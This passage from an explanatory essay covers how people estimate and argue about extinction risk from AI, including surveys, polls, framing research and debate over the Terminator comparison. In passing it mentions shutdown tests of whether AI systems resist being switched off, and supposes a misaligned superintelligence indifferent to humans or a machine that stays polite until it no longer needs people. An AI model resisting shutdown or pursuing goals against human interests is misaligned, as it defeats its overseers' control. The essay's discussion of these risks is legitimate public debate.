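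Research on wording supports his caution. In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they had to give a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". Asking for a percentage probably encourages people to pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Most surveys of AI researchers also ask for percentages.

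10% comes up suspiciously often. It was the median in the newer AI Impacts survey, the threshold in Hubinger's and Nanda's statements, and the figure Hinton endorsed. AI models tend to give it too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, so their answers add little independent evidence. Many people may say 10% to mean that something is unlikely but far too likely to ignore.

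A guess can still matter for decisions. Whether the chance is 1% or 20%, it is high enough to justify a great deal of safety research. The estimates are much less useful for settling who is right, because Hubinger and the superforecasters could both be reasoning carefully from different assumptions about how AI works.

### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for those assumptions in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. They used several AI models to identify each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated. They sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements.

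This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The models then searched these pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

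Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Disagreements about present facts were half as common as their share of the premises would suggest, and disagreements about values were also less common than expected. The guests mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible but disagreed about whether it would happen.

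LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects gradual improvement and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of errors forever, and he thinks one failure could be final.

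Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the chain of causes they described, and found 70 chains. The leading pessimistic one was the argument from indifference, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans (14 arguments by 12 speakers). Among optimists, the leading argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term (10 arguments by 10 speakers). Six others relied on Zador and LeCun's point that AI lacks evolved drives.

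The study has some weaknesses. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but AI models were also used for the harder task of classifying what each disagreement was really about. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a few talkative guests could strongly influence the results. Guests on a technology podcast may also have more values in common than members of the public do. The main result is still plausible, because an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes.

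This result is also hopeful because evidence can change people's minds about causes and forecasts more easily than about values. For example, shutdown tests provide direct evidence about whether designed systems resist being switched off.

### What the public believes

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely, and that 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. These figures may exaggerate how much more pessimistic the public is than AI researchers, whose median estimate was 10%, because YouGov asked for a verbal rating while AI Impacts asked researchers for a number. Someone who tells a pollster that extinction is "somewhat likely" may only mean that it worries them.

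These fears do not stop people from using AI. In the same poll, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can consistently fear AI and use it, because one person who stops using a chatbot loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

Polls since Coxon's resignation show broad support for caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slow. El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Egyptian news report, describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Nearly half wanted companies to slow down so that safety could be assessed, and another 30% wanted a temporary halt. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says that Americans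 want to slow development but not stop it.

Pollsters asked different questions before and after Coxon's resignation, so their results don't show whether he caused this mood. They also did not ask people what they thought an AI would want, so someone who imagines a hateful robot and someone who imagines an indifferent factory manager would both count as worried.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

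Many critics of the warnings think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. If so, even accurate warnings could do damage.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

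The result is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry and that extinction stories use it up. Ortutay and Sanders report a similar pattern in non-experimental data. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

But politicians and funders have to divide limited time and money, which survey participants don't. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on discrimination by hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also very different from seeing such stories for years. To test the stronger form of the charge, researchers would have to track what legislatures debate, what newspapers cover and which projects get funded. However, extinction stories might also bring new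 attention and money to AI policy as a whole, some of which would go to present harms.

### Hostile robots and indifferent machines

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, describe four hopes that recur in fiction, each with a matching fear. In one pair, people hope that AI will give them power over their enemies and fear that it will turn against them. *The Terminator* contains both, since the military builds Skynet for defence and then becomes its target.

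For *Scary Robots* (2019), they and Kate Coughlan asked a nationally representative sample of people in Britain about these eight stories. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that "AI" meant robots, which lends some support to complaints about newspaper pictures of the Terminator. But the survey did not compare people who had seen such pictures with people who had not, so it can't show that films caused the confusion or the fear.

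No published experiment seems to have directly compared a hostile-robot account of AI risk with an indifference account, so claims about which is more persuasive rest on experience or guesswork.

Such an experiment would be easy to run. It should vary motive and conduct separately, because the Terminator and the paperclip maximiser differ in both. Each participant could read one of four short scenarios, in which an AI either hates people or is indifferent to them, and either fights an open war or attacks without warning. Researchers could then ask how likely the scenario seemed, how worrying it was and what governments should do about it.

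Suppose that about half of readers find a scenario believable, and that changing the AI's motive moves this share by five percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, each group being compared would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people. Since every participant would help to test both motive and conduct, about 3,140 would be enough for the whole experiment, fewer than a third of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited. A further version could add the word "Terminator" to see whether the name itself makes a difference.

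### Whom the Terminator comparison might persuade

Without such evidence, people argue about the comparison from experience. skluug argued that it is accurate, but even an accurate comparison can put people off. In the discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that busy engineers and officials often decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention. If it sounds like a film, they may never reach the argument. They may also suspect that the person warning them got the idea from the film.

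skluug accepted much of this, and admitted that calling the denial of the likeness "fundamentally dishonest" had been too idealistic. Whether one thing is "like" another is partly subjective, and a short pitch can't explain every similarity and difference. But skluug thought that the right message depends on how hard the problem is. If a few researchers can solve it, advocates mainly need to persuade other researchers. If it needs public money on the scale of the Apollo programme, they will have to persuade voters, most of whom will never study the orthogonality thesis.

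Other commenters worried that people would learn the wrong lesson from the comparison, even if it got their attention. People who picture androids may think that only AIs with robot bodies are dangerous. They may also expect a war that humans could win. One reader complained that the films spend hours showing people beating machines in fights, which undermines the few minutes about Skynet. skluug replied that nobody wants to reach the point of fighting robot armies, so believing that humans could win would not make people complacent.

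One commenter found in conversation that mentioning the film did not make the risk seem less plausible to people. They easily set aside the time travel and androids, especially if he pointed out the differences at once, and the danger felt more real to them. He had repeated the standard denials himself before he watched the second film and saw how much of the real concern was in it. His experience offers skluug's side some support, but people willing to discuss AI risk with an enthusiast are probably more receptive than a busy official.

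Advocates who drop the Terminator comparison also need a replacement. In the interview that prompted skluug's essay, Kelsey Piper suggested the tobacco company Philip Morris. This draws attention to companies that sell a dangerous product, which may suit officials who already regulate companies. But it doesn't describe a system that acts on its own, and skluug doubted that it would give listeners a clear picture of what might happen. An advocate could use Philip Morris to explain how companies behave and the Terminator to explain what their product might do.

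The polls suggest that the practical problem has changed since that exchange in 2022, when advocates feared that nobody would take them seriously. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they are worried, so an image that only frightens people adds less than it once did. A clear account of motive could be more useful, because the motive affects which remedies make sense. People who think the danger is a hateful machine might be satisfied with a polite one, even though an indifferent machine could be polite until it no longer needed anyone's help.

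### Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

Critics also say that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Rules written to prevent a distant catastrophe may also do little about present harms, or cost small competitors more than large ones.

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once Anthropic's planned stock market listing made them rich. That is a fair question, but Hubinger's statement would be strange marketing either way, because he told potential investors that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build.

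The charge also doesn't easily explain the views of people with nothing to sell. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys do not seem to work for the leading companies, and about half of them still gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. LeCun, for example, now runs his own AI company. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims more carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

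The argument about regulation is stronger, because sincere employees can work for companies that use their fears selectively. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the main AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A slowdown could cost those companies a great deal of money, but if it applied to every company, it might also preserve their lead. According to El Balad, about twenty technology executives then agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety measures, including independent evaluations of their models, without any new binding federal rules. The companies gained credit for caution but remained free to change their minds. In the Quinnipiac poll, by contrast, 86% of Americans wanted the law or some other authority to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.
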